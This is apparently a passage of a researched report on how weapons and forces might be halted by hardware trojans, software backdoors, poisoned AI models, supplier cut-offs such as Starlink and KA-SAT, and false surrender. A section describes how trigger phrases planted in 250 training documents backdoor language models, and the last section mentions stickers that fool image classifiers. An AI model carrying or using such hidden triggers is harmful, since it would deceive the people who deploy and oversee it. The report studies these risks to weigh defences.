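These are the hardest cases, and inspectors can tell most cells apart. In a separate trial, the same method found every swap that other researchers had planted in the four chips, but it also raised many false alarms in the 65 nm chip.

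In most of the lookalike pairs, the two cells do opposite things. For example, one passes a signal on unchanged and the other reverses it, so an attacker could swap them to turn a no into a yes. Dorschel and colleagues designed a 28 nm processor in which two swaps gave every program full privileges. They didn't manufacture it, and because the trojan had no trigger, a test of the privilege checks would have exposed it. Adding a trigger would take many more swaps.

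Sharper images wouldn't solve the problem, because the lookalike cells have the same patterns. But designers can avoid using these cells. Leaving nine types out of the 28 nm design increased its area by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still swap in one of the omitted types, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

That remedy doesn't help against changes to the dopants. Some microscope techniques can show dopants, but using them on a whole chip is expensive. Even ordinary imaging is costly for the lower layers. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

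Designers can also arrange a chip so that an attacker has little room to add anything. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes an exercise in which four teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to protect 7 nm layouts against three attackers. Even the most highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

### Switches in software

Software is easier to tamper with than a finished chip, because a supplier or an intruder can change it after delivery through an update. It is also easier to repair. Once someone finds the switch, the owner can remove it with another update, whereas a bad chip has to come out of the weapon. Reading the source code helps, but a tampered compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor, can add a switch that appears nowhere in the source.

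Many backdoors are accidents. A researcher quoted by Schneier on Security estimated that about 20 per cent of home routers and half of industrial control computers have one, mostly because programmers forgot to turn off a debugging feature. An enemy who finds such a feature can use it just as well as one who planted it, so investigating the supplier's loyalty isn't enough.

### Poisoned AI models

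An AI model learns its behaviour from examples instead of being programmed line by line, so an attacker can insert a switch by tampering with the examples. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested this on language models, which learn from huge collections of text, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

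The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the normal training documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger phrase appears in its input, and then produces gibberish.

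The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. If success depends on the number of documents instead, larger models may be easier to poison, because their makers collect more text from more places and an attacker has more chances to insert poisoned documents.

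The team repeated the experiment with a trigger that made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage. Phrases that resembled the trigger mostly had no effect, so testers who guess almost the right phrase may miss the backdoor.

Making a model produce gibberish on command is a kind of false stop, but these results fall short of showing that an army could be disabled this way. The leading models of 2026 are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and the pattern may not hold at their size. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching trigger, at rates the researchers couldn't explain, and developers normally do a lot more training after the stage the researchers poisoned. Gibberish is also easy to notice, so a headquarters that used a language model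 to summarise reports would lose a tool but could go back to reading the reports.

A drone that picks targets with a camera could be more exposed, though the study didn't test image models. If an attacker poisoned the drone's training pictures, the trigger could be a pattern painted on the roof of a truck. The enemy wouldn't need to transmit anything, and blocking radio signals wouldn't help, because the pattern would reach the drone through the camera it needs to find targets. But an army that trains its model on its own pictures gives outsiders far fewer chances to poison them than a company that collects text from the public web.

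### Have states used hidden switches in war?

The best-documented case of supply-chain sabotage killed people rather than halting weapons. In September 2024, pagers and then hand-held radios used by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded across Lebanon, killing dozens of people and wounding thousands. Israel had hidden explosives in the devices before Hezbollah received them, and its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later acknowledged approving the operation. The attack showed that an intelligence service can get thousands of tampered devices into an enemy's hands and set them off together. But a missile manufacturer that knows its suppliers would be a harder target than Hezbollah, which was buying ordinary commercial products. Pagers are also easy to trigger because they are built to receive messages.

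The evidence for a switch in Syria's radar is much weaker. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria, and Syrian air defences failed to stop them. Commentators speculated that someone had hidden a switch in the radar's commercial chips. Nobody has publicly produced such a chip, and jamming or an intrusion into the air defence network would explain the failure just as well.

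The story about a code to disable the Exocet, a French anti-ship missile, rests on one man's memoir. Argentina used Exocets against British ships during the Falklands War of 1982. The French psychoanalyst Ali Magoudi later wrote that President François Mitterrand had told him, shortly after one hit HMS Sheffield, that Margaret Thatcher was demanding codes to disable the missiles. Other accounts dispute this. After the Sheffield, Exocets hit two more British ships, the second two days before the Argentine surrender. If Britain did get a code, it evidently didn't work on those missiles. France could instead have helped by explaining how the missile's radar finds ships, so that the British could jam or deceive it.

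Claims about hidden switches also followed the American operations in Venezuela and Iran in 2026. President Trump suggested that American expertise had turned off the lights in Caracas during the January raid, but a blackout is evidence of an attack on the power supply, not of a switch inside a weapon. Network equipment that fails during an air campaign may contain a backdoor, but it may also have lost power or been attacked through an ordinary software flaw. Investigators would need the failed equipment and its records to determine the cause, and no such examination has been made public for either operation.

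A government with a working switch has reason to keep it secret, because a victim who learned of it would look for it and remove it. The government may therefore save the switch for a major war. Secrecy could explain why there is so little evidence of these switches, but so could the difficulty of making them work.

### Which defences are worth their cost?

A government can have its chips made in a factory it trusts, as the United States does for most of the microelectronics in its nuclear weapons. But Yang and colleagues cited a forecast that a production line for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion by 2020, and armed forces alone buy too few chips to justify that. A government could settle for an older, cheaper line. An older line has one advantage, since Dorschel and colleagues found fewer lookalike cells in the older generations. However, a trusted factory will still manufacture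 any trojan that a dishonest designer, or the seller of a circuit block, has put in the design.

Inspection with an electron microscope destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Sampling works for a trojan added at the factory, because every chip made from the altered design will contain it, but it works badly against someone who swaps individual chips later. Suppose 10 chips in a batch of 1,000 are doctored copies. Inspectors who destroy 20 chips have only an 18 per cent chance of finding one. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to destroy about 260. The money is probably better spent on guarding shipments and controlling who repairs the weapons.

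Buying from several suppliers limits the damage one compromised supplier can do, but gives the enemy more places to try. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. With one supplier, the chance of losing the whole fleet is 5 per cent. If two suppliers each equip half the fleet, the chance of losing all of it falls to 0.25 per cent, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 9.75 per cent.

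Designers could instead put chips from three suppliers in every drone and have it act on the output that at least two of them agree on. The enemy would then have to compromise two of the chips, and the probability of that is about 0.7 per cent. This adds weight and cost, and the circuit that counts the votes becomes a target. The three suppliers may also share a weakness, for instance if they all buy the same test circuit. The makers of the American train-brake devices had a weakness in common.

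Another option is to monitor the running chip for unusual timing or power use. A small trojan may be impossible to notice this way. In simulations, the A2 trigger used at most about half a microwatt, while the processor's consumption varied between roughly 17 and 24 milliwatts depending on the program. A factory that adds a trojan could also sabotage any monitoring circuit on the same chip, so the monitor should be a separate part from a different supplier.

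Designers also have to decide what the drone does when the monitor raises an alarm. If it shuts down, an enemy who can provoke a false alarm has another way to halt it. A better response is to hand control to a simple backup controller that can do little more than keep the drone flying and obey signed orders. The backup needs far fewer circuits than the main computer, so inspectors can check it much more thoroughly, but every drone has to carry the extra part.

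## Can a supplier switch off a force in wartime?

A supplier can switch off part of a force in wartime if the force depends on a service the supplier runs. In February 2026, SpaceX cut off Russian units' satellite internet at Ukraine's request. A supplier has much less power over equipment that works without connecting to the supplier's systems, although it can degrade that equipment over time by withholding parts and data. Unlike the secretly planted switches in the previous section, a supplier's switch is usually known to exist, because the company needs it to bill customers, fix faults and block stolen devices. An enemy who breaks into the company's systems can also use the switch.

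### How a company comes to hold a halt mechanism

Companies build tools to manage their customers, and most of these tools can also shut a customer out.

| What the company controls | Ordinary purpose | How it could stop a unit | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Billing, blocking stolen devices | Refuse to connect the unit's devices | Almost at once |
| Coverage map | Obeying each country's radio rules | Stop serving the area the unit is in | Almost at once |
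| Updates | Fixing faults | Send software that disables or restricts the device | When the device next installs an update |
| Licences | Making customers renew | Let the software's permission expire | At the next licence check |
| Cloud access | Running software on the company's own computers | Close the login or the service | Almost at once |

A company can cut off a single device through its account, but changing the coverage map affects everyone in the area, including both armies if they use the same service. Withholding updates or licence renewals takes longer to have an effect. If a program checks its licence once a month, for example, a unit could keep working for up to a month after the company stops renewing it.

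The decision may also come from the company's government. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to a government programme that supplies commercial satellite images, and Maxar, which ran the service, had to apply the suspension. In September 2025 Microsoft itself decided to disable some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit, after newspapers reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The unit had reportedly moved its data elsewhere by then.

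A supplier that cuts off its service can halt a force whose commander never ordered it to stop. The cut-off can also keep a real stop order from getting through if the commander sends stop orders over the same service as everything else.

### Starlink near Kherson in 2022

Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service. A user needs only a small dish, called a terminal, and the signal is hard to jam. Ukrainian units came to depend on Starlink within weeks of Russia's invasion in February 2022.

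In July 2025 Reuters reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had ordered a cut in Starlink coverage during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the autumn of 2022. Three people familiar with the matter said he told a senior engineer to shut down service around Beryslav, in Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces. At least 100 terminals lost service. Zadorozhnyy writes in *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* that units at the front lost their connection, which disabled drones and disrupted artillery. The sources said Musk feared that a Ukrainian success might provoke Russia to use nuclear weapons.

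SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate. Musk had already written in March 2025 that, whatever he thought of Ukraine's policy, "Starlink will never turn off its terminals". The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since a company can stop serving an area without turning off any terminals. But SpaceX denied the report in general, so its account still conflicts with that of Reuters's three unnamed sources.

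The military effect is harder to judge. A Ukrainian military source blamed the outage for the failed encirclement, but encirclements can fail for many other reasons. Ukraine still retook Kherson in November.

That same September, Ukraine wanted to use Starlink to guide naval drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea. Musk's biographer first wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there, then corrected himself, saying that coverage near Crimea had never been on and that Musk had refused a request to extend it. The drones would have lost their link either way, but a refusal is easier for a company to defend. An army can also find out beforehand that there is no coverage by testing its equipment in the area.

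### The approved list of February 2026

Russian troops were also using Starlink, on terminals they had captured or bought through other countries. By early 2026 they had put some on attack drones. BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) reports a widespread belief that a drone with a Starlink terminal took part in a deadly attack on a moving passenger train in Kharkiv region in January 2026.

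SpaceX reportedly began with a speed limit, cutting off terminals that moved faster than about 75 kilometres per hour. This affected long-range attack drones, which fly much faster, but not terminals in trenches. The limit was quick to apply because SpaceX didn't need to know who owned each terminal. But that meant it also affected fast Ukrainian drones, and terminals at Russian headquarters kept working.

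Next, at the request of Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, SpaceX switched off every terminal in Ukraine that was not on the defence ministry's list of approved terminals. BBC News dates this to 1 February, but other accounts say 4 or 5 February, perhaps because registration took a few days. Private users had to register their terminals with their personal identity numbers before SpaceX reconnected them.

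The list identifies terminals but not the people holding them. Russian soldiers tried to bribe Ukrainians to register terminals for them, and Ukraine's security service warned that helping them was treason. If Russian troops captured an approved terminal, it would presumably have kept working until someone reported it missing.

Volunteers from a Ukrainian group called InformNapalm posed as a service that could reconnect the soldiers' terminals, and moved the conversations into closed chat groups to make the service look secret. Russian soldiers sent in the details of their terminals, and some paid, for a total of $5,000. The group says it identified 2,425 terminals, from Crimea to Gomel in Belarus, and that Ukrainian artillery and drones then hit many of those near the front. Impostors in earlier wars mostly had to persuade soldiers to stop or move, whereas these soldiers had already lost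 their connection and asked for help. An army that may lose a supplier needs authenticated ways to reconnect as well as to stop.

### How much did the cut-off hurt Russia?

Most of the evidence consists of what people at the front saw or guessed.

| Claim | Who made it | How much weight it can bear |
|---|---|---|
| Russia lost half its capacity to attack | One Ukrainian drone operator | An estimate; he mentioned numbers but gave none that others could check |
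| Russian units switched to radio and cable | Several Ukrainian soldiers | First-hand, but each saw one part of the front |
| Russian operators could no longer steer drones onto targets 100 to 250 kilometres behind the front | A Ukrainian analyst | Plausible, because those drones needed the link, but not a count of strikes |
| Drone and artillery attacks continued as before | One Ukrainian soldier | First-hand and local, and against his own side's story |
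| No effect on operations | Russian officials on state television | They had every reason to say so |

The switch to radio also helped Ukraine because soldiers found Russian messages easier to intercept. But some soldiers thought the weather and planned troop rotations might explain the quieter front. Territory is the nearest thing to a measured effect. Media reports in mid-February credited Ukraine with retaking more than 200 square kilometres in a few days, but a spokesman for the army's Southern Command disputed that this was a major counteroffensive and described more modest goals. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the cut-off.

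It is also unclear how long the advantage lasted. On 19 February, less than three weeks after the list took effect, a former Ukrainian intelligence officer told BBC News that Ukraine probably had a couple of months to exploit it. The drone operator who gave the 50 per cent estimate had "no doubt they will adapt". The evidence therefore supports a disruption lasting some weeks, and claims that it would last longer are forecasts.

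The case shows that SpaceX can switch off one side's terminals across a whole front. The company could also apply the same kind of list to Ukrainian units.

### Could Anthropic disable a model in military use?

A dispute between the Pentagon and the American company Anthropic raised the same worry about AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's language model for national security work, in March 2025. The terms barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not been written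 with AI surveillance in mind.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

The Pentagon said in its first court filing that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or alter the model's behaviour before or during operations if it felt its red lines were being crossed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. In an internal memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael added that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also said the company had told negotiators that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to get an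 exception to a red line. If so, that requirement would also have been a halt mechanism, because an operation needing an exception would have had to wait for the company's response.

Anthropic replied that it could not see into or technically control a deployed model and had no "kill switch", Axios' *Anthropic* reported. Its staff told the California court that a deployed model doesn't change by itself, and that the company can't access, alter or shut it down. The company also can't see what the Pentagon types into the model. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they install it.

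In the ordinary commercial version, Anthropic runs safeguards that can detect use it considers harmful as it happens, and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. So whether Anthropic can switch the model off depends less on the model itself than on whose computers run it and who controls the safeguards.

### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the Pentagon no longer offered any evidence that the company could interfere with a deployed model, and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future one. Judge Rita Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing.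 She also held that the designation didn't meet the legal definition, which requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The other case went directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026), which in April asked the parties whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. On 25 September the court upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

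The law in that case is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review (2026) explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training as manipulation because the company uses it to stop Claude from doing certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges didn't doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that motive was irrelevant under this law. They also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute.

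Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it do. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful terms the government disliked. National Law Review says an ordinary software company might now qualify as a supply chain risk if it can cut off a customer for non-payment or send out updates. Most of the controls in the table at the start of this section would fit that description.

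Neither court found that Anthropic had a remote off switch. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to Anthropic by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had abandoned that claim and that the appeals court relied on the company's training of the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The evidence against a switch comes from Anthropic's own employees, but the Pentagon, which controls the systems and said it was auditing them, produced nothing to contradict that evidence.

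The Pentagon's argument is stronger for refusals trained into a model before delivery. The situation itself triggers such a refusal, so nobody has to send a signal. Testers can look for refusals, but they can't try every situation a war might produce. This worry isn't specific to Anthropic, though. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, which left trust in the company as the difference.

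People who accept these facts still disagree about who should decide. AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, says a company embedded in military systems can't keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Seventeen former national security officials replied in an October brief that companies will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

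Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court was likely to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November.

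### How attackers used KA-SAT's own controls

A supplier can be loyal and still lose control of its switch. KA-SAT is a satellite that provides internet service across Europe, and Ukraine's armed forces were among its customers. Viasat, the American company that owned the network, later published an account of how attackers disabled tens of thousands of its modems on 24 February 2022, the morning Russia invaded:

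1. The attackers got in through a badly configured VPN device, which staff use to reach a network from outside.
2. From there they moved to the part of the network that operators use to manage customers' modems.
3. Shortly after 3 a.m. UTC, modems in Ukraine began sending floods of traffic that made it hard for other modems to stay online.
4. About an hour later, the attackers sent management commands to a large number of modems at once.
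5. The commands overwrote important data in the modems' memory, so the modems couldn't reconnect.

The commands in step 4 were of a legitimate kind and came from the proper part of the network, so stronger authentication between the network and the modems would not have helped. A subsidiary of another satellite company was running the network for Viasat at the time, so a customer who had investigated only Viasat would have missed the network's operator.

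Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems, although the attack had not permanently damaged the originals. The effects spread well beyond Ukraine. In Germany, about 5,800 wind turbines lost their remote monitoring but kept generating electricity because they could run without the link. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

How much it hurt Ukraine's army is disputed. Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first spoke of a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, but later said the satellite link had been a backup to land lines, so the effect was smaller than people had assumed.

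A limit on how many devices the console can command would have reduced the damage. If operators had needed a second person's approval to reach more than 100 modems an hour, disabling 30,000 without it would have taken twelve and a half days, and somebody would have noticed. But the limit would also slow an urgent repair, or a cut-off like the one SpaceX made in 2026.

### Drone makers and the 1001 firmware

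Both armies in Ukraine fly large numbers of small drones made by the Chinese company DJI. DJI's software keeps drones out of certain areas and limits their height, and a new drone has to be activated before it can fly normally. In March 2022 Fedorov asked the company to stop Russian forces from using its products. DJI said it couldn't switch off individual drones. It offered to block flights over the whole of Ukraine if the government formally asked, but this would have grounded Ukraine's DJI drones too, and drones without the update could have kept flying. The following month DJI suspended sales in both countries, but this didn't affect drones already there or bought elsewhere.

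Russian programmers wrote replacement software for DJI drones, called 1001, that removes DJI's restrictions. Technicians load it through special terminals that connect to the developers' servers, so the army came to depend on a small group of volunteers instead of on DJI. In July 2025 the developers announced that unknown attackers had broken into those servers, put false messages on the terminals and disabled the distribution system. The developers told users to disconnect their terminals.

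The developers said the software itself was safe and that drones already carrying it could still fly. Nobody outside the group has confirmed this, and the developers would want to reassure their users. If they were right, the attack delayed the conversion of new drones but did not halt any in use. The attackers might have done more harm by secretly replacing the software with a version that failed on a chosen date.

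### Is there a "kill switch" in the F-35?

In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, some European politicians and commentators claimed that it could remotely switch off the F-35 fighters it sells to allies. The Pentagon's F-35 office said there was no kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. Nobody has published evidence of such a switch. The sellers would deny having one whether or not it existed. But building one would be risky, because they would lose a great deal if a buyer found it, and an enemy might learn to use it against American jets.

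F-35 buyers' dependence on the United States is well documented. They draw spare parts from a shared pool, manage maintenance through an American-run computer system, and need regularly updated files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. If the supplies stop, the jets can still take off, but fewer will be fit to fly over time. Suppose an air force has 40 aircraft, and each day 2 per cent of those still flying need a part it can't get. After 30 days, about 22 could still fly (40 × 0.98³⁰). Out-of-date radar files wouldn't ground any aircraft, but they would make missions more dangerous.

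A remote off switch would be a true halt mechanism because it could ground the fleet in minutes, and an enemy who stole the code could do the same. Withholding parts is too slow to stop a mission already under way, and an enemy can't do it with a forged message. Withholding parts gives the United States more influence over a long war than over a single battle, so for a small country that expects a long war, it may be a more serious problem than an off switch.

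### Contracts, local hosting and second suppliers

A contract can require the supplier to give notice, keep spare parts in the buyer's country or pay for an unjustified cut-off, but it can't restore a link in the middle of a battle. Going to court can take weeks or months. In the Anthropic case, the first emergency hearing came about two weeks after the company sued, and the California court took 171 days to reach its main ruling. The supplier's government may also override the contract. A contract is most useful against a slow withdrawal, where six months' notice gives the army time to change suppliers.

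With local hosting, the army runs the software on its own computers and nobody outside has a login. This removes the supplier's off switch for an AI model, a map or a maintenance program, but an army can't do this with a foreign satellite network. The army has to install updates itself and may put them off, which leaves old faults for an enemy to find. Its own administrators control the console, so it needs the protections that KA-SAT's operators lacked. Local hosting also leaves in place anything the supplier built or trained into the product.

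A second supplier gives the best protection for communications, provided it doesn't share a government or a ground station with the first. It is expensive, though, and its service may be much worse. Ukrainian military intelligence published an intercept, which BBC News couldn't verify, in which a Russian soldier called the domestic satellite terminal meant as a replacement "total crap". An army also has to use the backup regularly so that its soldiers know how it works before they need it.

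A poor backup may still be good enough for stop orders, which need far less capacity than video. A commander who has lost the main supplier could still call off an attack, as long as the drones carry a receiver for the backup.

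## Can false surrender or false emblems stop an autonomous weapon?

A false surrender or a false red cross could stop an autonomous weapon if its designers have programmed it to respect genuine ones. The enemy would not need a radio or a stolen key. There is no well-documented public case of this. Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones and ground robots, but people were controlling those machines remotely.

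### The duty to hold fire

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on anyone who is "hors de combat", or out of the fight. This includes prisoners, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too badly wounded to defend themselves. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The article also covers anyone an attacker should have recognised as out of the fight, so an army can't easily excuse an attack by saying that its weapon couldn't tell.

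Medical units display a red cross, red crescent or red crystal to show that they are legally protected. The emblem doesn't create that protection, so a hospital is still protected without one, and an ammunition truck isn't protected by displaying one. But a drone's camera records only the outside of the truck. Like the Polish railways' radio-stop, a painted emblem is weak as a halt signal because anyone can copy it.

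### Perfidy and lawful ruses

Article 37 defines perfidy as leading an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, intending to betray that trust. The Ukrainian Red Cross's *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* gives the example of a fighter who pretends to be wounded and then kills the person who comes to help. Pretending to surrender or to be a civilian can also be perfidy.

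A ruse misleads the enemy about something other than legal protection. The article lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful examples. The false orders in Operation Corona would probably also count as a lawful ruse. German pilots obeyed them because they trusted their controllers, not because they thought the law protected anyone.

Article 37 forbids perfidy only when it is used to kill, injure or capture an enemy. The American military manual is narrower and suggests that capturing people this way may be lawful, according to CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*. Article 38 bans any improper use of the red cross and any deliberate misuse of the white flag, whatever the result. Article 39 bans using neutral countries' flags and uniforms, and bans using the enemy's during attacks or to help military operations.

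Suppose five soldiers raise their empty hands to a drone, wait until it leaves and go back to their trench. They have stopped an attack, but they have harmed nobody and shown no flag or emblem, so they probably have not broken any of these articles. This example supports the argument in *Law-of-War Perfidy* that states have narrowed the ban until it is inadequate.

### Can a machine recognise surrender?

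The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) accepts in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that a machine may be able to find enemy soldiers, for example by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a gun. He thinks it is much harder for a machine to tell that a soldier has dropped the gun, left cover and raised his hands.

Working out what those actions mean is even harder. Signals of surrender differ between countries and between types of unit, so Sparrow argues that the machine has to recognise intentions. The soldier must intend to stop fighting and submit, and to show this to the enemy so clearly that ignoring it would be unreasonable. Because some surrenders are false, the machine also has to judge whether the soldier is sincere.

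The first part of this argument is weaker now that software that tracks people's arms and legs in video is common, although smoke, darkness and speed still cause trouble. The part about intentions remains more convincing, since a man with one arm raised may be surrendering, waving to a friend or about to throw a grenade.

Scholars also disagree about how well the machine must perform. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues for comparing it with real soldiers, who also shoot people trying to surrender. In his view, using the machine saves lives if it makes fewer of these mistakes. Trabucco, in *Beyond the Ban*, also compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues, against critics, that such weapons are a step towards less brutal warfare despite their real limits. Sparrow objects that armies already expect soldiers to do better than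 they do, by making every reasonable effort to check. He also considers requiring near-perfect accuracy from machines, because a person who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked.

All these standards count only attacks on people who have surrendered. A weapon that never attacked anyone would meet even the strictest of them, so an army also needs a limit on how often false surrenders succeed.

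Another reply is that the machine needn't recognise surrender if the person launching it can check for it before launch. Sparrow finds this plausible for weapons that strike soon after launch at targets under observation. He compares them to a torpedo, which may travel for 40 minutes and sink a ship that has surrendered in the meantime. He calls such a sinking a tragedy but not a war crime. A false surrender can't stop such a torpedo, because it doesn't respond to any surrender, real or false. Sparrow is undecided about weapons that search a wide area for weeks or months, because they are more likely to meet someone who has surrendered and no person will have checked the target.

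He also considers ways to avoid the problem, and most of them give the enemy a different way to stop the weapon.

| Proposal | Why it might protect people who surrender | What an enemy could do |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every attack | The person can judge the signal | Jam the link |
| The weapon attacks only units that are firing | Those units haven't surrendered | Stop firing while the weapon is near |
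| The weapon attacks only uncrewed vehicles | Nobody is on board | Make them look crewed |
| All units carry a radio beacon that signals surrender | A machine can easily detect it | Switch the beacon on, then off again when the weapon leaves |
| The weapon attacks only tanks, ships or submarines | Their surrender signals are clearer | Give the signal falsely |

Sparrow points out that the enemy's response in the second row is lawful, because soldiers may stop firing to avoid attention. Relying on beacons would also endanger anyone without one. A tank crew might carry a beacon, but many infantry and militia fighters wouldn't, and the weapon would ignore their raised hands.

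Sparrow prefers the last proposal. A tank crew usually surrenders by turning the gun backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out, and software might recognise these actions. A submerged submarine's surrender is even easier to recognise. The American CAPTOR mine attacked only submerged submarines, and a submarine can surrender by surfacing.

### Accepting every white flag or demanding proof

Suppose an autonomous drone meets 1,000 groups of soldiers, of which 80 want to surrender. If it spares everyone who raises their hands, the other 920 groups have good reason to raise theirs too. Once they all do, only 8 per cent of the apparent surrenders are genuine. The designers could add a test that is passed by 90 per cent of the genuine groups and 30 per cent of the others. The drone would then attack 8 groups that were surrendering and spare 276 that were not.

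Human soldiers face the same problem, but they can take prisoners, whereas a drone that flies away leaves a fighter who surrenders to it armed and free. Sparrow adds that if no troops are near enough to take them prisoner, people who surrendered sincerely to a machine may rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. He worries that armies would then suspect every surrender to a machine, which he thinks would be disastrous.

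Designers can make false surrender less worthwhile without making it fatal. A drone could use a loudspeaker to tell soldiers to leave their weapons, walk into the open and lie down, then watch them until troops arrive. Soldiers who were pretending would at least lose their weapons and some time. But the drone would have to stay, so a few soldiers could keep it occupied, and a missile or a one-way attack drone couldn't wait. The drone also couldn't treat disobedience as proof of a trick, because wounded soldiers may be unable to walk and others may not understand the order.

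### Surrenders to drones and robots in Ukraine

In January 2026 the Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid published a video of three Russian soldiers leaving a shelter with raised hands, taking off their equipment and lying down in front of an armed ground robot. The video can't be independently verified (Kohlmaier 2026, *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers*). The robot has AI-supported targeting, but a human operator controls it from a safe distance.

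Similar claims came both before and after. B1 TV's *Războiul viitorului. Doi soldați ruși s-au predat unor roboți ucraineni* relays a Ukrainian commander's account that two Russians surrendered to drones and ground robots in the summer of 2025, without a shot being fired and with the operator kilometres away. The Russian state agency РИА Новости's *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026) reports that a Russian drone guided a Ukrainian soldier to Russian positions to surrender.

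In the largest claimed case, Ukraine announced that it had taken more than 250 prisoners in an operation that used remotely controlled robots behind Russian lines. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, could not verify the claim. The video shows human soldiers guarding the prisoners, some of whom describe eating bark and grass after their supplies ran out, so hunger may explain these surrenders better than the robots do.

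If the accounts are true, soldiers will surrender to a machine, and a person watching through its camera can recognise the surrender. The accounts are not evidence that software could have recognised it alone.

Evidence of false surrender is thinner. Oleg Fedorishin, DevDroid's head of research, warned that a surrendering soldier might attack the troops who approach him or set off a grenade. Antena 3's *„Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre”* adds that Ukraine has reported such attacks. Fedorishin thinks robots are useful here because the worst result is some destroyed metal. These reports concern attacks on captors, not soldiers who pretended to surrender so that a drone would leave them alone. That trick could easily go unrecorded, especially if the drone's operator never realised it had worked.

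### Markings that fool recognition software

An enemy can also change how software classifies an object. In research published in 2018, a few black and white stickers made a program classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A year later, Belgian researchers hid a person from a common detection program by holding a printed picture in front of the person's body. In 2021, OpenAI found that one of its models labelled an apple an iPod after someone stuck a paper note reading "iPod" on it.

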